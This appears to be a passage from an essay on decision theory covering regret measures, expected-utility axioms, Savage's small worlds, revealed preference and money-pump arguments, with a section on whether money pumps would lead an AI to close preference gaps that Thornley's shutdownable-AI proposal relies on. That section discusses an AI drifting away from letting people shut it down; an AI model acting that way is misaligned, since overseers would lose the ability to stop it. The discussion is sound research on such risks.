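Suppose the right answers over 100 rounds are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and a learner gets 50 of them right. If the comparison class contains only "always guess 0" and "always guess 1", the learner's regret is zero, because each of those also gets 50 right. If we add "alternate, starting with 0", which gets all 100 right, the learner's regret rises to 50. Enlarging the class cannot lower regret, because the best predictor in the smaller class is still in the larger one.

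Constant guesses are a reasonable standard when the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Orabona (2019) points out in *Online Learning* that a single best prediction is then the optimal strategy. For example, the best way to predict a biased coin is to always guess the likelier side. For arbitrary sequences, Orabona notes that a single fixed prediction may no longer be a good competitor, and a sequence of predictions may be a better one. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) uses the broadest such standard, comparing the learner with every possible sequence of actions.

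The gap between two comparison classes can grow very quickly. Lecture notes from the University of Washington use an example by the computer scientist Elad Hazan, in which one stock alternately doubles and halves in price while another does the reverse. After any even number of days, each stock is back at its starting price, so an investor who put $100 into either one has $100 and no regret relative to buying and holding a single stock. An investor who splits the money equally between the two, and rebalances to equal halves every morning, gains 25% a day and has about $931 after ten days.

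Why not always use the widest class? The guarantees get weaker as the class grows. In fact, without some limit on the opponent, there is no useful guarantee even for two constant guesses. Shalev-Shwartz credits the argument to Cover. An opponent who waits for each guess and then declares the opposite answer can make the learner wrong in all 100 rounds, while the better of the two constant guesses is wrong in at most 50. The usual remedy is to let the learner guess at random and make the opponent fix each answer before seeing the guess. With a finite class of |H| predictors and T rounds, some learner then has an expected regret of at most

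√(0.5 · ln|H| · T).

Over 100 rounds, this comes to about 6 for the two constant guesses, 7 if we add "alternate", and 26 for a class of a million predictors. It comes to about 59 for all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of guesses, which is useless because guessing by coin toss gives only 50 mistakes on average.

A well-chosen class can reduce the number of mistakes. When the answers alternate, a learner designed to compete with "always 0", "always 1" and "alternate" would make at most about 7 mistakes on average, while the learner in the example made 50. However, the designer has to think of alternation in advance, or at least choose a larger class that includes it.

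### Low regret and exploitation

Whether a learner whose average regret shrinks towards zero can be exploited also depends on what that regret is measured against. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews results on a learner that plays a game repeatedly against a strategic opponent. The baseline is what the opponent would earn by committing to one fixed strategy and letting the learner find its best response. Some learners with vanishing regret against constant actions let the opponent earn more than that by changing strategy as the learner adapts.

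In games with one learner and one opponent, the learner can prevent this by keeping a stricter measure, swap regret, low. Swap regret compares the learner with versions of itself that consistently replace one action with another, such as a seller who charges $5 every time the original charged $4. Suppose a learner in the guessing game starts with 1 and always guesses the opposite of the right answer. Its regret against constant guesses is 50, but its swap regret is 100, because swapping every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 would have made all its guesses right. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that if a learner's average swap regret vanishes, an opponent can't earn more than the baseline in the long run. If the learner has only two actions, vanishing ordinary regret is enough.

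This protection can fail when there are several learners. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) describe an online marketplace where each seller uses a pricing algorithm and the owner tries to take as much of the profit as possible. Even if every algorithm has vanishing swap regret, the owner may be able to manipulate the sellers as a group, because each seller's guarantee covers only changes to that seller's own actions. They construct algorithms that protect the whole group, but all the sellers must adopt them, and the algorithms must find a Nash equilibrium in every round, meaning a combination of strategies where no seller can gain by being the only one to change. They also prove that, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, no fast method could provide this protection in every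 game.

Ordinary regret also holds an opponent's actions fixed, which is a weakness when the opponent reacts to what you do. Imagine two petrol stations on the same road. Each earns $3,000 a day if both charge a high price and $1,000 if both charge a low price. A station that undercuts the other earns $5,000. Your rival starts high and then copies whatever you charged the day before. If you charge the high price for 100 days, you earn $300,000. The low price would have earned you $500,000 against the prices your rival actually charged, so your ordinary regret is $200,000. But if you had charged the low price every day, your rival would have done the same from the second day, and you would have earned $104,000.

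*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) therefore proposes policy regret, which compares a learner's results with what would have happened if it had played differently from the start. Relative to the two constant prices, your policy regret is zero. The paper also proves that no learner that sees only the results of its own actions can guarantee that its average policy regret approaches zero against every opponent, though a learner can guarantee this if the opponent's memory is limited, as your rival's is. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same kind of measure and specifies which policies count as alternatives. To make a forecast about any agent whose competitors react to it, we need to name the alternatives and know how others would have responded to them.

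### When falling short is not irrational

An agent that takes P2 while (20, 20) exists is inefficient over the four plans. Whether it made a mistake depends on why it didn't take the better plan.

If producing 20 units of each good takes a machine that the agent has no access to, the plan was unavailable, and the 30% figure reflects the agent's circumstances rather than its judgement. An engineer deciding whether to buy the machine might still find the figure useful.

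The agent may also not have known about the plan or how good it was. The stallholder who hasn't heard about the station pitch is choosing well among the places she knows. We can find out whether ignorance is the cause by telling her about it. If she then moves to the station, her preferences were not at fault. If she believes us and stays on the corner, either she cares about something besides money or she is making a mistake.

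Comparisons made in hindsight often use knowledge that nobody could have had at the time. If a fair coin decides the answers in the guessing game, every learner makes 50 mistakes on average over 100 rounds, however carefully it reasons. One of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of guesses always matches the answers exactly, so every learner has an average regret of 50 relative to the class of all such sequences.

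Finally, finding a better option may take too much effort. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, derives Simon's satisficing by weakening contraction consistency, and shows that this amounts to dropping the assumption that people fully perceive their own preferences among the options. For example, a diner with a list of 200 wines might order a decent red, but choose another bottle over it if those two were the only ones on offer. These choices violate contraction consistency, but comparing all 200 bottles would take too long.

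Schmidtz's rule for when to stop searching can justify missing a very large gain. Suppose the agent with P2 has a 5% chance of finding a plan worth 20, which would add 14 units. Searching then gains 0.7 units on average. If searching uses up one unit, the agent does better not to search, even if it ends up with 30% of what it could have had. If a faster computer reduces that to half a unit, the agent should start searching, though its utility function is unchanged.

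## What the expected-utility theorems assume about the available choices

Once we know an agent's utility function, we can easily measure how far the agent falls short of maximizing it. The expected-utility theorems are supposed to show that the agent has a utility function by deriving one from its preferences, which requires a great many preferences. Three outcomes are enough to make infinitely many lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about an agent that can rank any two of them, so it doesn't cover an agent that only ever faces a few.

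### A short list of lotteries

We could fix the traveller's utility for Bangkok at 0.75, with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, because we could offer any lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Suppose instead that a travel agency offers only two choices, each between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. The traveller chooses Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is 50%, and the lottery when it is 90%. Any utility for Bangkok between 0.5 and 0.9 is consistent with both choices, so we can't predict which the traveller would choose if the chance of Cardiff were 70%.

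Some of the axioms can't fail when the list of options is short. Completeness holds automatically if preferring an option just means choosing it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because the agent has to choose something. Continuity can't fail on a short list either, even for someone who violates it in general by refusing the slightest extra risk of death for any sum of money. Suppose we see a thousand of this person's choices, with sums of at most $10,000 and extra risks of at least one in a million. An expected utility maximiser who valued staying alive at $20 billion would have made the same choices.

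An agent can also satisfy every axiom that applies to its menus when no utility function fits it. Suppose the taxi passenger, whose preferences among cities go in a circle, never gets to choose between cities, only between these lotteries:

| The passenger picks | and turns down |
|---|---|
| 50% San Francisco, 50% San Jose | 50% Berkeley, 50% San Jose |
| 60% San Jose, 40% Berkeley | 60% San Francisco, 40% Berkeley |
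| 70% Berkeley, 30% San Francisco | 70% San Jose, 30% San Francisco |

Transitivity doesn't apply because no lottery appears on two menus, and independence doesn't apply because no pair of lotteries is a mixed version of another pair. Yet no utility function fits all three choices. The first requires a higher utility for San Francisco than for Berkeley, the second for San Jose than for San Francisco, and the third for Berkeley than for San Jose. If the passenger had to rank every lottery, independence would let us remove the part that the two lotteries in each row share, and we would again find cyclic preferences among the cities.

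### Acts that nobody could perform

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with stated probabilities. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. In his theory, an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

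| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelet |

Gaifman and Liu (2015) point out in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that a ranking of these three acts can't determine the cook's probabilities and utilities. Savage's proof uses a much larger set of acts. Assigning one of the six consequences to each of the two states gives 36 acts, and his theorem also requires infinitely many states. Six of the 36 are constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. One of these, which no cook could perform, yields a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten.

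The constant acts help separate how much an agent wants something from how likely the agent thinks it is. The stallholder puts the chance of sun at 80% and values a dollar equally in any weather. She would make the same choices if she put the chance at 50% and a dollar were worth four times as much to her on a sunny day. Her expected utilities for ice cream and umbrellas would be 210 and 65 instead of 84 and 26, both 2.5 times as high. Savage's probabilities are unique only on the assumption that a consequence is worth the same in every state. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) credits the economists Jacques Drèze and Robert Aumann with spelling out this difficulty.

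One defence of the impossible acts is that the agent only has to compare them, not perform them. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) argues that this is a weak requirement, because we can add options without having to change the agent's original preferences. That is true, but it doesn't help an observer much. If the original choices fit some utility function, they usually fit many, and each ranks the added options differently. If they fit none, as with the passenger's three lottery menus, every extension violates an axiom.

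Gaifman and Liu's own solution requires only two constant acts, one better than the other, such as winning $50 and winning nothing. The cook's choices between bets on different events show which events the cook thinks more likely, and from enough of these choices we can work out a probability for each event. To find the utility of breaking the egg into the saucer, we look for an event such that winning $50 if it happens is exactly as good as using the saucer. If the event has a probability of 0.3, the utility is 0.3. This removes the need for the miraculous omelet, but the cook must still rank bets on events of almost any probability. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) uses a much poorer set of acts, but only by taking the way the agent values outcomes as given.

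Others would rather replace the framework. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that Savage's theory requires agents to rank acts they know to be impossible, such as making a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip. It favours the theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which agents assign probabilities to their own acts. That theory avoids impossible acts, but in general it doesn't yield a unique set of probabilities.

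### Small worlds and the grand world

The cook's three acts don't specify what the cook will do if the omelet is spoiled. Savage would replace "break it into the bowl" with several acts, such as breaking it into the bowl and having toast if the omelet is spoiled. In principle, the same applies to every later choice, so a person would make only one decision, choosing a plan for the rest of their life that covers every contingency. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" as a practical demand, and thought even a game of chess was too complex to plan this way. People therefore apply the theory to a small world, a simplified problem with few states and few acts. He couldn't say how they should choose one, and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience.

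In one of his examples, Jones can spend $1,000 on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. The obvious small world treats these as three certain prizes. But buying the convertible is a gamble, because the car is fragile and makes up for that only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm. Say the convertible is worth 10 units to him with the holiday and 4 without, and the sedan is worth 7 either way. If Jones assumes the holiday will happen when he thinks of the convertible, he ranks the convertible first. If he refines the problem to include a 40% chance of the holiday, the convertible is worth 6.4 and he ranks the sedan above it. Adding the risk of illness in the family might put keeping the money ahead of both.

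Savage also found a less obvious problem, which can arise even if Jones takes the whole grand world into account whenever he chooses. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Jones will get a job on the coast. Having the convertible is worth 9 units with the job and 1 without it, so 5 on average. A ticket that wins the car if he gets the job is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. A ticket that wins the car in 80% of lottery draws is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4. Jones prefers the first ticket. An observer who treats the car as a fixed prize will conclude that he thinks the job more than 80% likely. In general, the small-world probability of an event B is

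Q(B) = P(B) × (average value of the prize if B happens) ÷ (average value of the prize),

where P(B) is the real probability. For Jones's job, this comes to 0.5 × 9 ÷ 5 = 0.9. His choices among such tickets satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so no consistency test within that small world would reveal the error. Anyone who used the 90% figure to predict whether Jones will give up his flat could be badly wrong.

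Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled like this, but he could not find a practical test for it and called that a reason for caution. The two probabilities agree if the difference in value between the prizes doesn't depend on the event, as when the event is drawing a particular number from a drum.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, concludes that Savage's theory holds only in small worlds, where you can work out in advance how you would respond to any news. He says Savage called using the theory anywhere else "utterly ridiculous", but Savage's remark was about planning a whole life in detail, and he kept such planning as the ideal his theory describes. Binmore's argument doesn't depend on the quotation. In a large world, you may hear something whose implications you never considered, and it can then be reasonable to change your mind about which of two events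 is more likely, in ways the theory would forbid. He adds that a game is a small world almost by definition. So the theory suits a chess program well if we consider only its moves in the game and ignore its effects on the laptop.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, treats every small world as something people construct. On this view, someone who analyses a decision by expected utility is arguing that it resembles a gambler's choice in a game of chance, and the analogy may be good or bad. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's theorem under changing awareness*, tries to say how an agent should move from one small world to another. Under his six axioms, an agent that becomes aware of new states or outcomes rescales some of its old utilities and probabilities by fixed rules. These rules give a standard for staying coherent as the small world grows, but a particular person or machine, such as Jones,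 who swaps his first choice for his second, might not follow them.

### Three pairs and a triple

Economists who study observed choices face the same problem of missing menus, even when the choices involve no uncertainty. Suppose an agent picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {c, a}. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that if an agent picks x when y is available, it never picks y from a menu that contains x. These choices satisfy the axiom because no two options appear together on more than one menu.

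If the agent must also choose from {a, b, c}, every choice violates the weak axiom. It picked a over b, b over c, and c over a, so whichever option it picks now, it has already rejected that option in favour of another on the menu. Calling the three options tied doesn't help, because the agent had a definite favourite in each pair. The choices from the three pairs therefore satisfy the weak axiom only because this fourth menu was missing.

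Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that an agent that satisfies the weak axiom on every finite menu chooses as if from a single ranking. Sen later showed that the larger menus aren't needed, as long as every pair and every triple is included. If an agent picks a over b and b over c, then under the weak axiom it can pick only a from {a, b, c}, so it can't pick c from {a, c}. Including the triples therefore makes its choices between pairs transitive. For ten options, the axiom has to hold on 45 pairs and 120 triples instead of all 1,013 menus with at least two options.

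The strong axiom of revealed preference forbids cycles of any length, so choosing a over b, b over c and c over a violates it even if the agent never chooses from all three together. If an agent picks one option from each of a finite number of menus and satisfies the strong axiom, some ranking explains all its choices, whichever menus those are. An observer who has seen only some of an agent's choices should therefore check the strong axiom. But satisfying it shows only that a ranking exists. The passenger's choices from the three lottery menus satisfy it, because no lottery appears twice, but no expected utility maximiser would make them.

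### A bet you can decline

Besides consistent choices, the argument about AI needs a theorem that connects maximising expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies. In *Let's look for coherence theorems*, Valdes states one candidate precisely and then refutes it. The conjecture is about a single player who knows the rules of a game but not some hidden fact, and who may play for infinitely many turns. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the hidden fact is, and better in at least one case. According to the conjecture, any strategy that isn't dominated has the highest expected utility for some probabilities and some utility function that respects the player's preferences.

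In Valdes's counterexample, the hidden fact is a whole number. You can decline to play or pick a whole number. You lose if you pick the hidden number and win if you pick any other. Winning is better than declining, which is better than losing.

Declining isn't dominated, because whichever number you pick might be the hidden one. To see that it never maximises expected utility, let winning be g better than declining and losing be l worse. If the probability that n is the hidden number is p(n), then picking n instead of declining changes your expected utility by

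(1 − p(n)) · g − p(n) · l,

which is positive whenever p(n) is below g / (g + l). The probabilities of all the numbers can't add up to more than 1, so some number must have a probability below that threshold. Suppose winning gets you a biscuit worth 1 unit and losing costs you a million. At most 1,000,001 numbers can have a probability of 1/1,000,001 or more, so at least one of the first 1,000,002 numbers is a better choice than declining.

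The proof is correct if losing is only finitely bad. If losing were infinitely worse than declining and every number had some chance of being the hidden one, declining would be best, but such preferences violate continuity. When the loss is finite and every number has some chance of being the hidden one, no strategy is best, because there is always another number that is less likely to lose.

The counterexample disappears if both you and the hidden number are limited to the numbers one to ten. When all ten are equally likely, declining is optimal if losing is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, and the conjecture lets us choose a utility function that meets this condition. But if you can pick any number while the hidden number is still between one and ten, you can pick eleven and always win. Declining is then dominated, although only the set of numbers you can pick has changed.

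A commenter on the post objected that the test is too lenient, since it lets a player turn down every good bet just because losing is possible. Valdes replied that we can't appeal to the odds, because the theorem is supposed to establish that the player acts as if there were odds. Another commenter expected undominated strategies to come closer to maximising as the world gets richer, as long as the agent's preferences stay simple by comparison. That claim would be more relevant to AI, but nobody in the discussion could state it exactly, and Valdes doubted it.

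### When undominated choices do maximise something

The conjecture can also fail with finitely many options, because it allows outcomes that the player can't compare. Suppose you can't rank a holiday against a piano, even with $10 added to either. You can choose the holiday and $10 for certain, the piano and $10 for certain, or a coin toss that gives you the holiday on heads and the piano on tails. Neither certain option dominates the coin toss. If the coin lands on heads, for example, you can't say that the piano and $10 would have been better than the holiday. But no utility function makes the coin toss best, because its expected utility is at most that of the better prize, and you could have had that prize with $10 added.

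Valdes thought the conjecture was provable for games that last one turn, and left open games with a limited number of turns. The coin toss is a counterexample in both cases, and the number game amounts to a single choice from an infinite list. The conjecture does hold if the player can rank all the outcomes and there are finitely many outcomes, turns, actions and possible observations. As Savage did, we can treat a plan for the whole game as one choice, and there are then only finitely many plans. For any undominated plan, we can find probabilities and a utility function that make it the best.

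That result relies on our freedom to choose the utility function. The earlier example had three options, with payoffs in sun and rain of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the payoffs are utilities, (4, 4) is undominated, but no probabilities make it best. If the payoffs are dollars and utility is the square root of the dollars, (4, 4) is best at even odds, with a utility of 2 against an expected utility of about 1.6 for each of the other options.

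To get a theorem for a utility function that is already fixed, we have to add random mixtures of the existing options. The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorems, set out in a 1950 book, are of this kind. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, connect them with a 1984 result by the economist David Pearce. Pearce's result is a special case, for finitely many states and options, of Cheng and Börgers's theorem that any option that no mixture strictly dominates is best for some belief.

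With two states, we can draw the proof. Each option is a point, with its utility in sun on one axis and its utility in rain on the other. The mixtures fill in the area between the points. If nothing is better than an option in both states, the option lies on the upper right edge of that area. We can then draw a straight line through the option that keeps the whole area on one side, and the line's slope gives odds of sun and rain at which the option is best.

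This works only if the set of options includes its edge. Seidenfeld and colleagues extend the result to infinite sets of options only if they are closed, meaning that a set includes any option its members get closer and closer to. In Savage's example of a set that isn't closed, you may choose any income below $100,000, ignoring that money comes in whole pennies, so whatever you choose, you could have chosen more. In Valdes's game, picking larger and larger numbers brings you closer to an option that wins whatever the hidden number is. That option isn't available, but if it were, it would dominate declining.

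Allowing mixtures makes a difference in that game too. Suppose the biscuit has utility 1 and losing has utility −1,000,000. If you pick at random from the first 1,000,002 numbers, your chance of losing is at most 1 in 1,000,002 whatever the hidden number is, so your expected utility is slightly higher than if you declined. Declining is therefore undominated among the single strategies, but this random strategy dominates it when we compare them by expected utility.

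Cheng and Börgers point out that if every undominated option is best for some beliefs, as in such theorems, an observer who knows nothing about an agent's beliefs can predict only that it will avoid dominated options. That may rule out few options. The stallholder's choice to load umbrellas is undominated, and it would be best if the chance of sun were below about 44%. By her own beliefs, she is giving up $58 a day on average. She still qualifies as an expected utility maximiser under the theorem, but with beliefs she doesn't hold.

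## Money pumps and the offers an agent actually meets

The stallholder who loads umbrellas gives up $58 a day without anyone exploiting her. A money pump is a narrower kind of loss because it requires someone to make particular offers in a particular order. Conflicting preferences cause this kind of loss only if the agent receives those offers.

### A loss in some possible situation

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues that a set of preferences is irrational if there is some possible situation where it would lead an otherwise rational agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though the agent knew in advance what it would be offered. He thinks it doesn't matter how unlikely the situation is, because whether you are rational shouldn't depend on luck, and someone with circular preferences who never meets a trader has been lucky. He adds that he isn't trying to show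 that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects.

To predict that an AI or its developers will remove a conflict between the AI's preferences, we have to suppose that the conflict causes a loss they would notice, or that they think such a loss is likely enough to be worth preventing. Some people who make the prediction admit that this is uncertain. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) collects statements of the argument in *There are no coherence theorems*, and in one of them the losses occur "at least in some situations, though they may not arise".

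A standard of rationality can't treat every kind of loss in every possible situation as irrational. Suppose someone offers you a dollar, then another, and so on without end. You can stop whenever you like and keep the money, but if you never stop, you must give it all back and pay a fee. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping one offer later. Anyone who prefers more money to less, including an expected utility maximiser, will therefore miss a sure gain. For this reason, Gustafsson counts it as irrational to pay for what you could have kept, but not to pass up a sure gain.

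### Looking ahead

Gustafsson's opening example takes place in 1955, when a university has offered you a full professorship at $5,000. You would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much higher. You prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and you prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes you are back where you started, like the taxi passenger, and $60 poorer.

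If you know about all three offers in advance, you can avoid this by backward induction, which means working out your last choice first. At the last offer, you would pay to go from associate to full professor. Accepting the second offer would therefore return you to the full professorship $60 poorer, so you refuse it and remain an assistant professor, having paid $20 for a job you prefer to the one you had.

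A cleverer dean can still get your money. He first offers to leave you alone for $20. If you refuse, he will offer to make you an associate professor instead of a full one, and if you refuse that, an assistant professor, both for free. You know you would accept the last offer. Since you prefer being an associate professor to being an assistant professor, you would accept the second offer instead. Refusing to pay the $20 would therefore leave you an associate professor, and you would rather pay and remain a full professor. You could have remained one for free by refusing all three offers. If a few pennies wouldn't change your preferences, a longer version can get you to pay more than $1 million.

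The obvious defence is resolute choice, which means deciding at the start to refuse every offer and then sticking to that plan. Gustafsson rejects it because he accepts Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. On this view, when the dean makes his last offer and you want the assistant professorship more, your earlier plan gives you no reason to refuse. If you change your preferences so that you no longer want it, you can turn the dean down, but you have conceded that your old preferences were at fault.

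*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this principle leaves agents with no memory. That goes a little too far, because an agent could remember its plan and still see no reason to follow it. One reply to the post treats the memoryless agent as a toy problem that helps isolate what is wrong with circular preferences. A forecast depends more on whether an AI would stick to a plan than on whether doing so is rational, and it isn't hard to write a program that stores a plan and follows it. Such a program could have circular preferences and still keep both the professorship and the $20.

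### Preferred moves and available moves

*a confusion about preference orderings* (nostalgebraist, 2025) starts with a case in which the preferences are not circular. A clerk would most like to be a doctor, but would rather be a clerk than a medical student. Nobody can go straight from clerk to doctor, so the clerk should enrol in medical school, even though they like being a student less. An agent that prefers one state to another may therefore still move from the better state to the worse one.

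Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and these states include everything it cares about. If it can move between them for free, going round in a circle does it no harm, because it is exactly as well off when it gets back to A, even after ten thousand trips.

To get a money pump, we have to add money to the states. The agent starts in A with $10, pays $1 for each move, and returns to A with $7. If it could then move from A with $7 to A with $10, by making $3 appear from nowhere, the circle would again be harmless. The loss therefore depends on the three paid moves being available in the world and the move that would restore the money being unavailable.

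If the agent takes that fact into account, it will see that following its preferences one step at a time leads to A with $7, and it can stop sooner. An agent that can't look ahead will lose the $3, but it would also never enrol in medical school if it were in the clerk's position. nostalgebraist concludes that the money pump exploits a failure to plan, which would also hurt an agent with consistent preferences.

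The point about available moves seems right, and it applies to every money pump. Even the cleverer dean has to make his three offers in the right order. But planning isn't a complete defence, because an agent that plans by backward induction will pay the dean his $20 unless it can stick to a plan. nostalgebraist also concedes that it's unclear where a planner with circular preferences should stop, and wonders whether this is the real objection to such preferences.

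Planning also takes effort and knowledge, as several people pointed out in the comments. One commenter imagines someone who holds a voucher for A, redeemable later, and unexpectedly gets an offer to swap it for a voucher for B for a tiny fee. If they know nothing about future offers and prefer B, it's hard to see what their preference means unless they accept. Three such offers could bring them back to A with less money. By Gustafsson's standard, this wouldn't count against their preferences, because they didn't know what was coming, but a forecast of their losses would still include it.

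Another commenter describes a restaurant where you choose one of three pizzas and the waiter then lets you change your choice for $1. If you prefer olive to ham, onion to olive, and ham to onion, you will pay the dollar whatever you order first. Planning doesn't help, because although you could have had the second pizza for free by ordering it at the start, you would then have paid to change that one. The loss is small, though. In another version, the waiter rolls a die and offers you a change only on a six, then rolls again. You would need three sixes in a row to get back to your first pizza, and the chance of that is 1 in 216.

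Others defend the argument by treating the possibility of exploitation, even without actual losses, as a sign that the preferences are inconsistent. But as with the three pairs and the triple, the agent only gets stuck when it has to choose from all three options at once. An agent that only faces pairs could have circular preferences for years without any reason to fix them.

### Options an agent can't rank

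Few people would deliberately give an AI circular preferences, but some want to give it incomplete ones. Thornley has proposed a way to build AI that lets people shut it down, and *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* explains that the proposal relies on gaps, meaning pairs of options that the AI neither ranks nor regards as equally good. If money pumps give an AI reason to close these gaps, the proposal may fail.

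Suppose again that you can't rank a holiday against a piano, even with $10 added to either. Let A be the holiday with $10, A− the holiday without it, and B the piano. You start with A. A trader offers you B for it, and you may as well accept, because you don't prefer A. The trader then offers you A− for B, and you may as well accept that too. You now have the same holiday and have lost $10. But your preferences don't require you to accept either offer. You could keep the piano, and then the trader has only swapped it for a holiday and $10. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone.

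Thornley suggests removing the risk with a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one you have already turned down. Once you have given up A, you refuse A− and keep the piano. If your strict preferences are transitive and you can foresee the offers and your own choices, the policy never makes you act against a strict preference. It could do so only by ruling out an option because it is worse than A and leaving you only with something even worse. Everything you could get would then be worse than A, and you would have foreseen this and kept A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formally proves that agents with gaps need not follow dominated strategies.

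A commenter on Thornley's essay asked how adopting this policy differs from forming a preference, since if you will now always choose the piano over A−, you behave like someone who prefers the piano. Thornley replied that it depends on what counts as a preference. If reliably choosing the piano is enough, the policy creates one. But a preference might also require taking any opportunity to make the piano more likely and A− less likely, and the policy doesn't commit you to that.

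His point about timing is more useful for forecasting. The policy affects a choice only after the agent has turned something down. Money pumps might therefore lead an AI to settle its gaps one at a time, as it meets choices of the right form, and its preferences would be complete only after it had met a wide enough variety of these choices. Until then, the gaps could affect what it does. For example, it might swap the holiday for the piano, swap back, and then refuse the piano with $10 added. An agent that was indifferent between the holiday and the piano would accept that last offer.

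Gustafsson has a stronger money pump for gaps, which works by making the agent cautious. Suppose you have the holiday, and that even $20 either way wouldn't let you rank it against the piano. The trader will make up to four offers, and accepting one ends the trading:

1. Keep the holiday and pay $10.
2. Keep the holiday and pay $20.
3. Swap the holiday for the piano.
4. Swap the holiday for the piano and pay $10.

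If you are cautious, you would accept the third offer and take the piano for free, because otherwise you might accept the fourth, which would be worse. At the second offer, you would therefore be choosing between the piano and the holiday with $20 less, and you might pick either. To avoid the risk of paying $20, you pay $10 at the first offer. But you could have kept the holiday without paying anything by refusing all four offers.

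An agent that follows Thornley's policy, and knows that it does, doesn't need to be so cautious. After refusing to pay $10, it won't pay $20, and after refusing a free piano, it won't pay for one. Gustafsson would answer that options you've refused are gone and shouldn't affect what you do next. This is the same disagreement as with resolute choice, but it seems easier to side with the agent here, because resisting this trader only requires choosing consistently between things you can't rank, while resisting the dean requires turning down a job you want more.

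### Agreeing on trades in advance

John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to close them before it meets any trader. They picture such an agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If these are the only swaps on offer, they can be stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

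They can do better by signing a contract in advance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they will get a mushroom pizza and an offer to swap it for anchovy, and a 50% chance that they will get anchovy and an offer to swap it for pepperoni. This is how the chances work out:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses his veto | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 50% | 50% |

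The chance of anchovy is the same in both rows, and pepperoni has replaced mushroom, so both gain. If the odds were 40% and 60%, they could accept every swap to anchovy and two thirds of the swaps to pepperoni, which would again leave the chance of anchovy unchanged. Under the contract at even odds, they trade just like a single person who ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

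Thornley replies that an agent with gaps doesn't need to change its preferences to get this benefit. If it knows about the two possible offers, it can see which plan gives the better lottery and choose it. If it doesn't know about them, it has no reason to sign anything. His critics answer that an agent that might meet many different trades at random would have to settle its gaps in advance or risk following a dominated strategy.

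The contract seems to complete more of an agent's preferences when the agent expects more trades. If John and David expect only these two trades, they need to agree only about three pizzas. If they expected almost any trade in almost any order, their contract would have to cover most of what they disagree about.

### The offers that exploit a dislike of ambiguity

A recent money pump shows how specific the required offers can be. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider people who care whether they know the odds. Suppose a trader will toss a fair coin and draw a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. Each ticket is a bet on heads, tails, red or black, and pays $100 if that result comes up. Many people would rather bet on heads than on red, and on tails than on black, because they know the odds for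 the coin. Say that a ticket on either side of the coin is worth $50 to you, and a ticket on either colour $40.

The scheme uses news about whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning that the results are heads and red, or tails and black. If you hear that they match, a tails ticket and a black ticket will win in exactly the same case, so they are equally good. If you hear that they don't match, the result is either tails and red or heads and black. Suppose you then have no reason to favour either result, so the two tickets are again equally good. You prefer the tails ticket to the black one now, but you know you will stop preferring it whatever the news is.

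The trader can exploit this. You hold a tails ticket, and the trader offers to leave you alone for $1. If you refuse, you will hear whether the coin and the ball match, and the trader will then offer you a black ticket and $1 for your tails ticket. You know you would accept, because the two tickets would then be equally good. So if you refuse to pay, you will end up with a black ticket and $1, which together are worth $41 to you today. Keeping your $50 ticket and paying $1 is worth $49, so you pay. You could have kept the tails ticket for free by refusing both offers.

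A version of the scheme still works if you favour one of the two results when the coin and the ball don't match. If you favour heads and black, black becomes the better ticket and the same scheme works. If you favour tails and red, red becomes better than heads, and the trader can run the scheme with heads and red tickets. Elga and Gustafsson prove that some version works against any agent with these preferences, as long as the agent can rank all the tickets before and after the news, would pay a small amount to avoid ambiguity, and ignores possibilities that the news has ruled out. Some earlier versions of the argument relied on the agent continuing to choose rationally after making a mistake, but theirs does not.

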